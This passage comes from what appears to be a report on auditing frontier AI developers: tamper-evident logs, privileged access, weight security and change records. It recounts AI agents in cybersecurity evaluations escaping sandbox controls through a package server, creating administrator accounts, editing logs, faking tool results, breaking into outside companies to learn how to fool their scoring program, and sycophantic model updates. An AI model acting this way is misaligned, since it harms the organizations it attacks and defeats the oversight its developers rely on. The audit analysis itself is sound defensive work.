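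Even if the log matches the list exactly, the model may still be able to reach data outside the list, because some permitted services can pass traffic on. For example, a package server may fetch software from the internet when it doesn't already have a copy. The sandbox's traffic log would then show only the permitted connection to the package server. The auditor has to repeat the comparison for every permitted service that has outside connections.

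The auditor can also test the block directly. From inside the sandbox, with an agent's normal permissions, the auditor tries to contact a server they control that isn't on the list. The attempt should fail, the firewall should log it, and the server should receive nothing. The auditor should check the server even if the sandbox shows an error message, because some data may have left before the connection failed. The auditor should also contact a permitted destination, because if the sandbox's connection were broken, the first attempt would fail even without a block.

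Finally, the auditor checks whether any permitted service will fetch something from the auditor's server. These results cover only the routes the auditor tried that day, so the auditor also needs the history of the firewall's rules.

### Tamper-evident logs

These comparisons assume that nobody has altered the logs. Sequence numbers offer some protection because a gap, such as 1, 2, 4, shows that an entry is missing. But anyone who can delete an entry can probably renumber the others.

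A hash chain is harder to defeat. The logging system computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, entry<sub>n</sub>)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The table shows four entries from the engineer's request, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. In the last column, someone has rewritten entry 3 to hide the agent's attempt to reach the public website.

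| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer makes request | 5e0c | 5e0c |
| 2 | Agent reads three documents | b71a | b71a |
| 3 | Firewall blocks connection to public website | 29f4 | d803 |
| 4 | Agent saves note to memory | 8c6e | 417b |

If the culprit changed only the text of entry 3, the auditor would calculate the hash d803 but find 29f4 in the log. If the culprit also replaced that hash, the mismatch would move to entry 4. But someone with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from entry 3 onward, and the altered chain would pass the check. Deleting the last entry would also leave a valid chain, with no gap in the entry numbers.

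To catch these changes, someone outside the operator's control has to hold a copy of the latest hash and entry number. If the auditor received 8c6e as the fourth hash on the day of the request, a log whose fourth hash is now 417b can't be the original. A developer could send the auditor a full 64-character hash every hour without revealing what the entries contain, and a year of hashes would take up about half a megabyte. Anyone altering an entry would then have to do it before the next hash went out to avoid detection.

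Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors should look for missing log entries and verify that logs are kept in tamper-resistant storage, separate from operational data. The guidelines let the developer choose the method.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If an engineer turns logging off for an hour and an agent copies files in that time, the chain will still be intact. Regular entries confirming that the logger is running would expose the gap, but they wouldn't reveal a machine that was never connected to the logger. The auditor has to look for missing events in another system's records, or perform a known action and check that it appears in the log.

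### OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report describing the intended restrictions and what OpenAI later found in its records.

OpenAI ran each agent in a separate container, an isolated computing environment. The agents were supposed to get software from an internal package server instead of public sites, and some runs were supposed to have no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. But agents had been leaving each other messages on the package server since May and had also used it to reach the internet.

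| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Agent evaluations continued in June |
| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary |
| 5 July | An unauthorized user and administrator-level control of the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
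| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | OpenAI investigated and stopped the evaluations |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

OpenAI had recorded several warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but it didn't make the connection until a week after the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In its own report, OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board in early July, although responders had found it on 27 June. An auditor who checked only that the monitoring system produced alerts could have concluded that it worked, so the auditor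 also needed to check who read each alert and what they decided.

A simple network test could have been just as misleading. On 9 July, OpenAI's controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package server. A log of the containers' own traffic might have shown only permitted connections to that server.

Identity records offered another way to notice the problem. Until early July, many runs shared one credential for the package server, contrary to the Cloud Security Alliance's guideline that each identity should be unique. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Regularly comparing the server's accounts with a list of staff-approved accounts could have exposed such accounts earlier, if anyone had investigated the differences.

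Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had meanwhile reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in its own investigation, without knowing which model was responsible. The two companies connected their findings by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the address of OpenAI's package server. Most auditors won't have a victim's logs to compare with the developer's, so they should look for other outside records, such as a cloud provider's.

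### Anthropic's evaluations

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. It stopped the evaluations that day after finding transcripts in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

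In these evaluations, Claude had to find a secret on another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic described the infrastructure as separate from its sensitive internal systems and customer data. That separation protected the company but didn't prevent Claude from reaching other organizations' systems. PBS reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the three organizations hadn't detected them. Anthropic therefore had evidence of a break-in for about three months before it looked for any.

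Sampling would probably not have uncovered it. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access. For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, an auditor would have to draw a random share f of all the runs, where

(1 − f)<sup>6</sup> = 0.05, so f ≈ 39 per cent

That is about 55,000 transcripts. If the evaluation environment kept a complete traffic log, a computer could search it for every connection outside the test network in far less time. Investigators would still need the transcripts to find out what Claude did once it was connected.

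### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face logs

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice and spent six days there in total. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work but gave it free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000.

The team worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the main message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, many millions of tokens long. If each transcript had only one million tokens, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them.

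For its first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR took a random sample of posts from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Most of the relevant agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the selection held only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, selected by a simpler rule that covered agents that had used the main message board.

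METR repeated the test on the larger collection with 100 random messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a likely agent or its program, but could not identify an author for the last one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it. With only 100 messages, these estimates are somewhat uncertain, and the method the earlier sections used for clean samples gives 95 per cent lower bounds of about 95 and 87 per cent.

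This test is a good model for auditors because it used one record to check another for gaps. But it could not measure activity that left no message on that board, and METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking the computer for the date. METR tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighboring ones. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Such estimates are adequate for following an attack over several days, but they might not be precise enough to establish whether an approval came before or after a release.

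More seriously, some records were false. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the result of at least one tool call, so the transcript showed output that the command hadn't produced. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved fake results along with real ones, so an auditor would have to compare the reported result with a record from the system that the tool was meant to act on.

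Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect METR's transcripts, which came from a separate logging system. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. Daily hashes of the board, held outside OpenAI, would have made changes to older messages detectable.

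Because there was so much material, METR relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarize it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also found that the agents were often too quick to accept an attacking agent's account of its own behavior. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports.

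METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if its analysis agents had been deceptive. Its people checked what they could but had to take a good deal on trust. An auditor in the same position could use a model from another company, plant known events in the logs to measure how many the model finds, and have people read every passage that supports an important conclusion.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly, and the two had agreed on the questions and dates the review would cover. The review did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation had worked. It produced a detailed account of the agents' behavior, but an Illinois auditor would also have to examine the company's controls.

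### A model's written reasoning as evidence

METR's transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. These notes suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Investigators might have guessed from the network logs alone that the agents were looking for the answers to their tests.

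Written reasoning is weaker evidence of what happened. Many agents assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they put great effort into defeating a check that OpenAI had not included. This reasoning can also be hard to interpret. METR left one passage out of its report because it wasn't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

The absence of suspicious reasoning proves even less, since a model can act without writing down its reason. METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scoring program and found none, but it searched with the same unreliable analysis agents. An auditor can use written reasoning to decide which actions to investigate, then use tool, network and document records to establish what the model did.

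OpenAI now uses AI monitors to check models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor should ask to test this estimate by rerunning the monitors on the July transcripts. Running them on ordinary transcripts too would show how many false alarms staff would have had to handle.

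### Privacy and zero data retention

More detailed logs are more useful to auditors but can do more harm if they leak. Prompts may include medical histories or unpublished accounts, and tool logs may include passwords. Hugging Face's logs of the breach contained stolen credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face analyzed the logs with an open-weight model on its own hardware, so the credentials never left its systems.

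Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. An auditor who arrives months later has none of these conversations to sample. A similar problem arises when company policy prevents auditors from examining logs that customers control. In that case, the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines let auditors cite the policy and skip the step, or examine a test environment instead. Skipping the step may be unavoidable, but the audit report should disclose it as a scope limitation, which is a gap caused by evidence the auditor couldn't obtain.

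If the contract allows, a developer can delete the content of an interaction but keep a record that it happened. The log might show that an account used a certain checkpoint at 14:05, that the model read two documents, and that the firewall blocked one connection. An auditor could still compare this log with the access rules and network traffic, but could not judge whether the model had complied with a dangerous request.

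The developer could also keep a hash of the deleted text, so that a customer with a copy could prove it was genuine. But an ordinary hash doesn't hide short or predictable text. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, for example, and a computer can hash them all in less than a second to find the match. The developer should therefore use a keyed hash, which includes a secret key in the calculation. If the developer stores the text outside the hash chain and puts only the keyed hash inside, it can also delete personal data later without breaking the chain.

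The auditor can test the controls without reading anyone's private conversations by opening an ordinary customer account and sending invented requests. This would show whether the model stays within document permissions and whether the developer deletes the text. It wouldn't show how real customers use the model, and the auditor would have to confirm that the test account has the same settings as real customers' accounts.

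Customer privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold records of a developer's own agents. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both began in internal evaluations, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Internal logs may still contain trade secrets, employees' personal data and credentials, but auditors can read the logs on the developer's premises.

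## Records of who can reach the weights, the data and the safety settings

A developer that logs everything its agents do can still lose control of a model if the wrong person can copy the weights or switch off a safety filter. An auditor therefore needs to know who has this access, how they used it and who approved it. An Illinois framework has to cover security for unreleased weights, but someone could also do serious damage with other assets.

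| Asset | Where copies or versions may be | What someone with access could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training cluster, customer-facing servers, test servers, backups, researchers' computers | Run the model without safeguards, or replace it with an altered version |
| Training data | Company storage, suppliers' systems | Add poisoned documents |
| Training code | Code repository, engineers' computers | Change what the model learns, or take the methods to a competitor |
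| Safety classifiers (filters on requests and answers) | Customer-facing servers, configuration files | Turn a filter off or weaken it |
| System prompts | Configuration files | Change the model's behavior for every user within minutes |
| Logs | Logging system, archive | Remove the traces of any of the above |

To check who can reach the weights, the auditor has to start with a list of every copy. RAND (2024), a research organization whose report on securing weights supplied the field's common scale, warns that a thief can still steal them from a less secure copy when security is otherwise comprehensive. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An auditor can search the company's storage for the hashes of known checkpoints, but a copy converted to a smaller format will have a different hash, so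 it helps to search for very large files too.

Training code is harder to account for, because access records can show who opened it but not who described it to others. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can give away a valuable training method in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

### Who holds the access

An auditor has to count the developer's employees, the contractors who rate answers and test models, any cloud provider staff who run the machines, and the automated accounts that move checkpoints with nobody watching.

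Contractors were a weak point at Anthropic in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that members of a private Discord chat reached Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had called too dangerous to release, on the day the company announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what is probably the same episode, drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published in August. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes,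 and nobody took any weights.

An auditor who examined only employees' accounts or only the weight files would have missed this route. The list of holders therefore has to include keys issued to suppliers, the models each key can reach and the filters that apply. The article's headline refers to an earlier failure on the same contractor platforms, where a safety setting was off in a place ordinary customers never saw.

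AI agents also need their own entries in these records. Anthropic's August report disclosed an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, according to the blogger thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines include a control that restricts agents to the tools they need, but the audit steps printed under it cover users' consent to training and the removal of their records. An auditor would therefore have to design the test of agents' permissions.

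### An audit of 400 privileged accounts

Most of this work is familiar to IT auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that traditional IT and security audit skills transfer well to this work, whereas testing the models themselves requires AI specialists, who are scarce.

In this invented example, the developer gives the auditor a summary that lists 340 privileged accounts, meaning those that can reach the weights, the training data or the safety settings. The auditor sets the summary aside and watches an engineer query the identity system, which controls who can sign in to what. The query returns 392 accounts. The permissions on the storage systems show another eight that someone created directly on those systems. The total is 400, made up of 260 employees, 45 contractors, 15 cloud staff, 60 service accounts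 and 20 AI agents.

A computer can compare all 400 with other records, but judging whether someone needed access means reading the request and talking to a manager, so the auditor does this only for a sample.

| Test | Accounts covered | Result on 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person still work for the company or its supplier? | All 320 people | One contractor left on 30 June |
| Does each service account or agent have an owner who still works there? | All 80 | Four have no owner |
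| Does anyone hold two rights that the company's rules keep apart? | All 400 | Nobody |
| Has anyone used the account in the past 90 days? | All 400 | 57 unused |
| Did the right person approve the access, and is the need still real? | 59, at random | No exceptions |

For the leavers test, the auditor needs personnel records for the employees and supplier records for the contractors. The cloud provider may refuse to share its staff list, in which case the auditor would have only the provider's own assurance report for those 15 people. An unused account is not a violation by itself, but the developer should justify it or close it.

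If all 59 sampled accounts have a proper approval, as many as 18 of the 400 accounts could still lack one, at 95 per cent confidence.

The contractor is one exception among 400 accounts, or 0.25 per cent, and the storage log shows that nobody used his account after he left. The auditor still asks why it stayed open for 74 days, and learns that the personnel system closes employees' accounts automatically, while a contractor's account closes only if a manager remembers to send an email. The auditor then checks every contractor who left during the year and finds that nine of the 31, or 29 per cent, kept their access beyond the one day that company policy allows.

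The exception also casts doubt on the quarterly reviews in which managers check everyone's access. The developer can produce a signed form for every review, but in the July review, two weeks after the contractor left, his manager confirmed that he still needed access. In the year's reviews, managers removed access rights from 26 employees but no contractors.

Because of the exception, the auditor can conclude only that the developer promptly removes employees' access when they leave, not that it does so for everyone. If the developer promised in its framework to remove access within a day, the auditor has found a deviation, and whether it is material depends largely on what those nine accounts could reach. If the log had shown a large download in August, the auditor would be dealing with a possible theft.

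A list taken on one day also omits access that was granted and removed at other times. An administrator could grant himself rights at noon, remove them at one o'clock, and appear on no list. The auditor therefore needs the identity system's history of every grant and removal. This matters more at companies with good security, because they tend to replace permanent access with access that staff request for an hour or a day. The list of current holders might then be nearly empty, so the important list is of people who can request access.

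### Privileged sessions and acting alone

Permissions show only what people could do, so the auditor also reads records of privileged sessions, in which someone used administrator rights or opened the weights. It makes sense to pick the sessions that moved the most data, changed a filter or paused the logging, and to add some at random. The auditor compares the commands in each session with the reason the person gave beforehand. A properly signed approval does not excuse an engineer who asked for access to fix a faulty disk and then copied a checkpoint to another server.

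Many developers say that no single person can copy the weights. The auditor can test this claim with a harmless file that the developer stores in the same place and under the same rules as a checkpoint. An engineer with ordinary permissions tries to copy the file without a colleague's approval. The attempt should fail, appear in the log and alert the security team. The engineer then tries again with approval, which should succeed.

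The direct attempt is the one the developer will have prepared for, so the auditor should also try the ways round it:

- The engineer approves the request from a second account of their own.
- An automated account that can already read the file copies it on the engineer's instructions.
- The engineer uses the emergency procedure that lets staff skip approval during an outage.
- The engineer changes the code of the approval system, which may need only one reviewer.

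An AI agent with approval rights creates another gap, since one person might control both the request and the approval.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes a control under which a second employee must approve "access requests" for weights. On a plain reading, the second employee approves only the access, and what the first does during the session is left to other controls. An auditor would want to see whether someone with an approved session could copy a whole checkpoint alone.

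### What security certificates cover

Developers already buy outside assurance on security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that this assurance extends to company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. They note that developers usually display their certificates on a web page called a trust center. Three certificates come up most often.

| Certificate | What it covers | What an auditor should check for the weights |
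|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over a system that the company itself describes | Whether the description includes the training cluster and weight storage, and whether the report is Type 2 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company manages information security within a stated scope | The scope, and the list of controls the company chose or left out |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI work, including risk and impact assessments | Whether any evidence concerns access to weights, since the standard is mainly about management |

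All three depend on the scope of the audit, which the company proposes. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that this scope includes training environments, data pipelines and the infrastructure that serves the model.

A SOC 2 report might cover a developer's chat product and the interface through which businesses send requests. The accountants may have tested whether one customer can see another's data, whether staff need permission to open conversations, and how quickly engineers fix security flaws. These tests are useful, and the product's servers do hold a copy of the weights. But the training cluster, test servers and backups hold the same weights under different accounts, and a researcher can copy them without using the product. An auditor would therefore learn almost nothing about that researcher's access from a perfect result for the interface.

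A certificate can still save work. If a recent Type 2 report covers the identity system that also guards the weights, the auditor can read the accountants' tests and concentrate on what those tests left out. Anthropic makes the more modest claim that it has "attempted to broadly align" its program for protecting weights with the three frameworks, which does not mean that an outside assessor has examined the weight storage.

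### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report grades a company by the attackers it could resist, which certificates do not do, and the industry has largely adopted the report's vocabulary. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and people from national security agencies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the company of one of the report's co-authors, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The RAND report defines five security levels (SLs), each with a benchmark list of measures.

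| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort; not insiders | All copies on a few monitored systems; basic attack exercises |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
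| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network, except for models in use; eight layers |

RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that it would probably require help from national security agencies.

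An auditor can test a developer's security measures much more easily than its security level. The auditor can check whether several people must approve access, but whether the company "can likely thwart" a criminal syndicate is a prediction, and the experts disagreed about what it takes, especially at SL4 and SL5. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If even 60 of the 400 accounts in the example could read whole weight files, the developer would fail the stricter test. To soften the dispute, RAND suggests letting most staff work with the weights through software that does not allow copying. The auditor should therefore count the people who can read the files separately from those who can only run the model.

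The experts also argued about limits on how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits a second. If a thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of the size, the slower copy takes under five days. The limit only delays the theft, so it helps only if somebody notices the transfer in time. An auditor can check both the limit and the detection by sending out a large file of random numbers and seeing whether anyone calls about it.

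### What developers claim and what outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic has published more than most developers about its weight security, so its claims show how much a reader can learn from public documents. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard is a set of protections for models that might help people make weapons. Anthropic's May 2025 report listed limits on outgoing data, control over software on staff computers and two-party authorization. Its February 2026 report describes ten controls, including hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that only approved company devices can sign in to systems holding weights.

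Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and RAND's SL3 differ on insiders. SL3 is meant to stop them, including disgruntled employees. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from ASL-3, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The February report defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic's ASL-3 claim therefore doesn't cover the people an access audit is mainly about. The company acknowledges this and writes that protecting against them would take security investments beyond what it has achieved.

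The controls may still work against the insiders that the company's standard excludes, and two-party approval exists largely because of them. But an auditor who tests the company only against that standard could find full compliance and still reach no conclusion about an engineer with legitimate access. Anthropic seems to accept that the industry needs more. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy's 2026 version recommends that all developers guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4.

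Outside estimates put the industry's security at about SL3. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the security of frontier companies broadly equivalent to that level. The speaker in *Security* also offered an estimate, and warned that the companies do not state their levels publicly. ailabwatch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 is the right level for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them, but that real assurance would take SL5.

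Published reviews have done little to settle the matter. METR reviewed part of the February report with access to non-public evidence, but only the part on the risks of automated AI research. For the August report, thezvi notes that the trust that helps govern Anthropic had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. Anthropic also redacted some of what it wrote about two-party approval to protect public safety, which is reasonable in a public report but a poor reason to withhold the text from an auditor.

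### The change to Grok's system prompt

RAND's security levels cover only theft and copying of the weights, so a developer could reach SL5, the highest level, and still let one employee rewrite its model's instructions.

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used on the social network X. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt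 changes". Neowin reports that the company did not disclose who made the change.

The change was not obviously related to catastrophic risk, and it might not have breached the Illinois Act. But an employee who can add a political instruction without review may also be able to remove an instruction about weapons.

xAI had the right control on paper, but an auditor who sampled changes from the review system would have missed one that bypassed it. The auditor has to start from the prompts Grok actually used and look for the approval behind each one. It would also help to ask an engineer to try changing a harmless word in the live prompt without anyone else's approval. If that had worked in April, xAI would have known that engineers could skip its review.

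xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). An auditor arriving in March would have asked what the company had done to stop it from happening again, and tested those measures first.

After the May incident, xAI promised further checks on employees and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can follow the official changes there, but outsiders cannot tell whether the published prompts are the ones in use. An auditor with access to the servers could compare hashes of the published prompts and those in use at random times during the year.

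## Recording every change between two audits

An audit's conclusion applies to a baseline, meaning the exact model, configuration and behavior that the auditor examined. Developers keep changing their systems after the auditor leaves, and some changes, like the one to Grok's prompt, don't alter the weights. Anyone relying on the report eleven months later needs a record of what has changed and a way to decide whether those changes matter.

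### Four kinds of drift

People use the word "drift" for four different things, which leave different records.

| What changed | Example | Where an auditor could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further and keeps its name | Hashes of the weights on the servers |
| Configuration around the same weights | A new system prompt, filter cut-off or default setting | Hashes of the prompts and settings in use |
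| Surroundings | New kinds of users arrive, or a search tool returns different pages | Usage figures, tool logs and document logs |
| Behavior | The model refuses fewer harmful requests than before | Repeated tests, compared with the baseline |

A model's behavior usually changes because its files or surroundings changed, but an auditor can't infer one change from the other. A developer could retrain the weights with no measurable effect on refusals. An attacker could also plant instructions on a website that the model searches, while the developer's files stay the same. Comparing file hashes would detect the retraining but not the change to the website. Changes in the model's surroundings are also the hardest to document, because the developer may have done nothing that would create a record.

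Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, shows how this can happen through configuration. The Decoder reports that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users complained. An update on 26 March introduced a bug that Anthropic fixed on 10 April. On 16 April the company added a system prompt instruction to shorten answers, found that it reduced code quality, and removed it four days later.

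None of this affected the Claude API, so an auditor who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from those its customers used, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

A developer can deploy and withdraw new weights between two audits. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger or doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

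In less than a week, ChatGPT ran on the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and then the old weights again. An auditor who compared hashes of the weights from 23 and 30 April could have found that they matched.

The paperwork might also have looked good to an auditor, who could have found test results followed by a decision to launch. OpenAI had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched it anyway.

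OpenAI chose its tests poorly and misjudged how much the update mattered. It expected users to notice little, so it didn't announce the change in advance. By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, so a yearly audit would have examined only a fraction of the versions people used.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's users got worse answers, although the company had not meant to change its models' quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three faults in the systems that run Claude.

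The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. In the last week of August, a misconfiguration caused stray Thai or Chinese characters in some answers to English questions, and a code change exposed a compiler bug that could make the software discard the most likely next word. Anthropic did not say what share of requests these two faults affected.

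The share of requests misrouted understates how many people the routing fault affected. About 30 per cent of active Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30 per cent chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice the errors clustered, because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

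Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. The company acknowledged that it had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes.

Routing records would have been more useful to an auditor than samples of answers. A program could have compared the length of each request with the type of server that handled it, and found the misrouted requests without judging the quality of the answers. A similar routing fault could send dangerous biology requests to servers that have no biology filter, although neither this case nor OpenAI's was about catastrophic risk.

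### The baseline package

To recognize a change, the auditor needs a precise record of the starting point. No statute or auditing standard prescribes one for frontier models. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate should specify the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way the developer deploys the model. A fuller package might contain these items:

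| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every copy in service, including compressed versions |
| System prompts | Text and hash of each prompt, with the products that use it |
| Safety classifiers | Hash and cut-off of each one, with any accounts that get different treatment |
| Routing rules | Which requests go to which model and type of server |
| Serving software | Versions of the code and compiler, and the settings for choosing each word |
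| Tools and data | What the model can reach, and with what permissions |
| Test results | Questions, settings, scores and number of repeats |
| Conditions | What must remain true for the audit's conclusion to hold |

The auditor can hash the whole package and keep the hash, so that nobody can change the baseline unnoticed. The developer should also keep the baseline system in working order, because the auditor may want to ask the old and new versions the same questions a year later. The stored weights will be little use for this if nobody can rebuild the software that ran them.

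The conditions need the most thought. "The safeguards are effective" is too vague to test. A testable condition might be that, for every customer, the biology filter blocks at least 95 per cent of a fixed set of 500 hazardous requests.

### A relaxed filter, from request to reconciliation

Suppose this filter gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more. Drug companies complain that it stops ordinary research. The product team wants to raise the cut-off to 0.80 for 1,200 research accounts whose owners the developer has verified, out of 2 million in total.

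| Date | Step | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Change request | Who asked and why, old and new cut-offs, accounts affected, how to reverse the change |
| 7 March | Risk rating | High, because the change weakens a safeguard in the safety framework |
| 8–10 March | Tests | Results at both cut-offs, with the classifier's hash |
| 13 March | Approval | Head of safety, for the 1,200 accounts only, until 30 June |
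| 15 March | Release | Time, servers updated, hash of the new settings |
| Every hour afterwards | Reconciliation | Comparison of the settings in use with the approved ones |

The risk rating determines how much scrutiny the change gets, so an auditor should check it for wishful thinking. The product team might call the change minor because it affects only 0.06 per cent of accounts, even though someone trying to make a weapon needs only one of those accounts.

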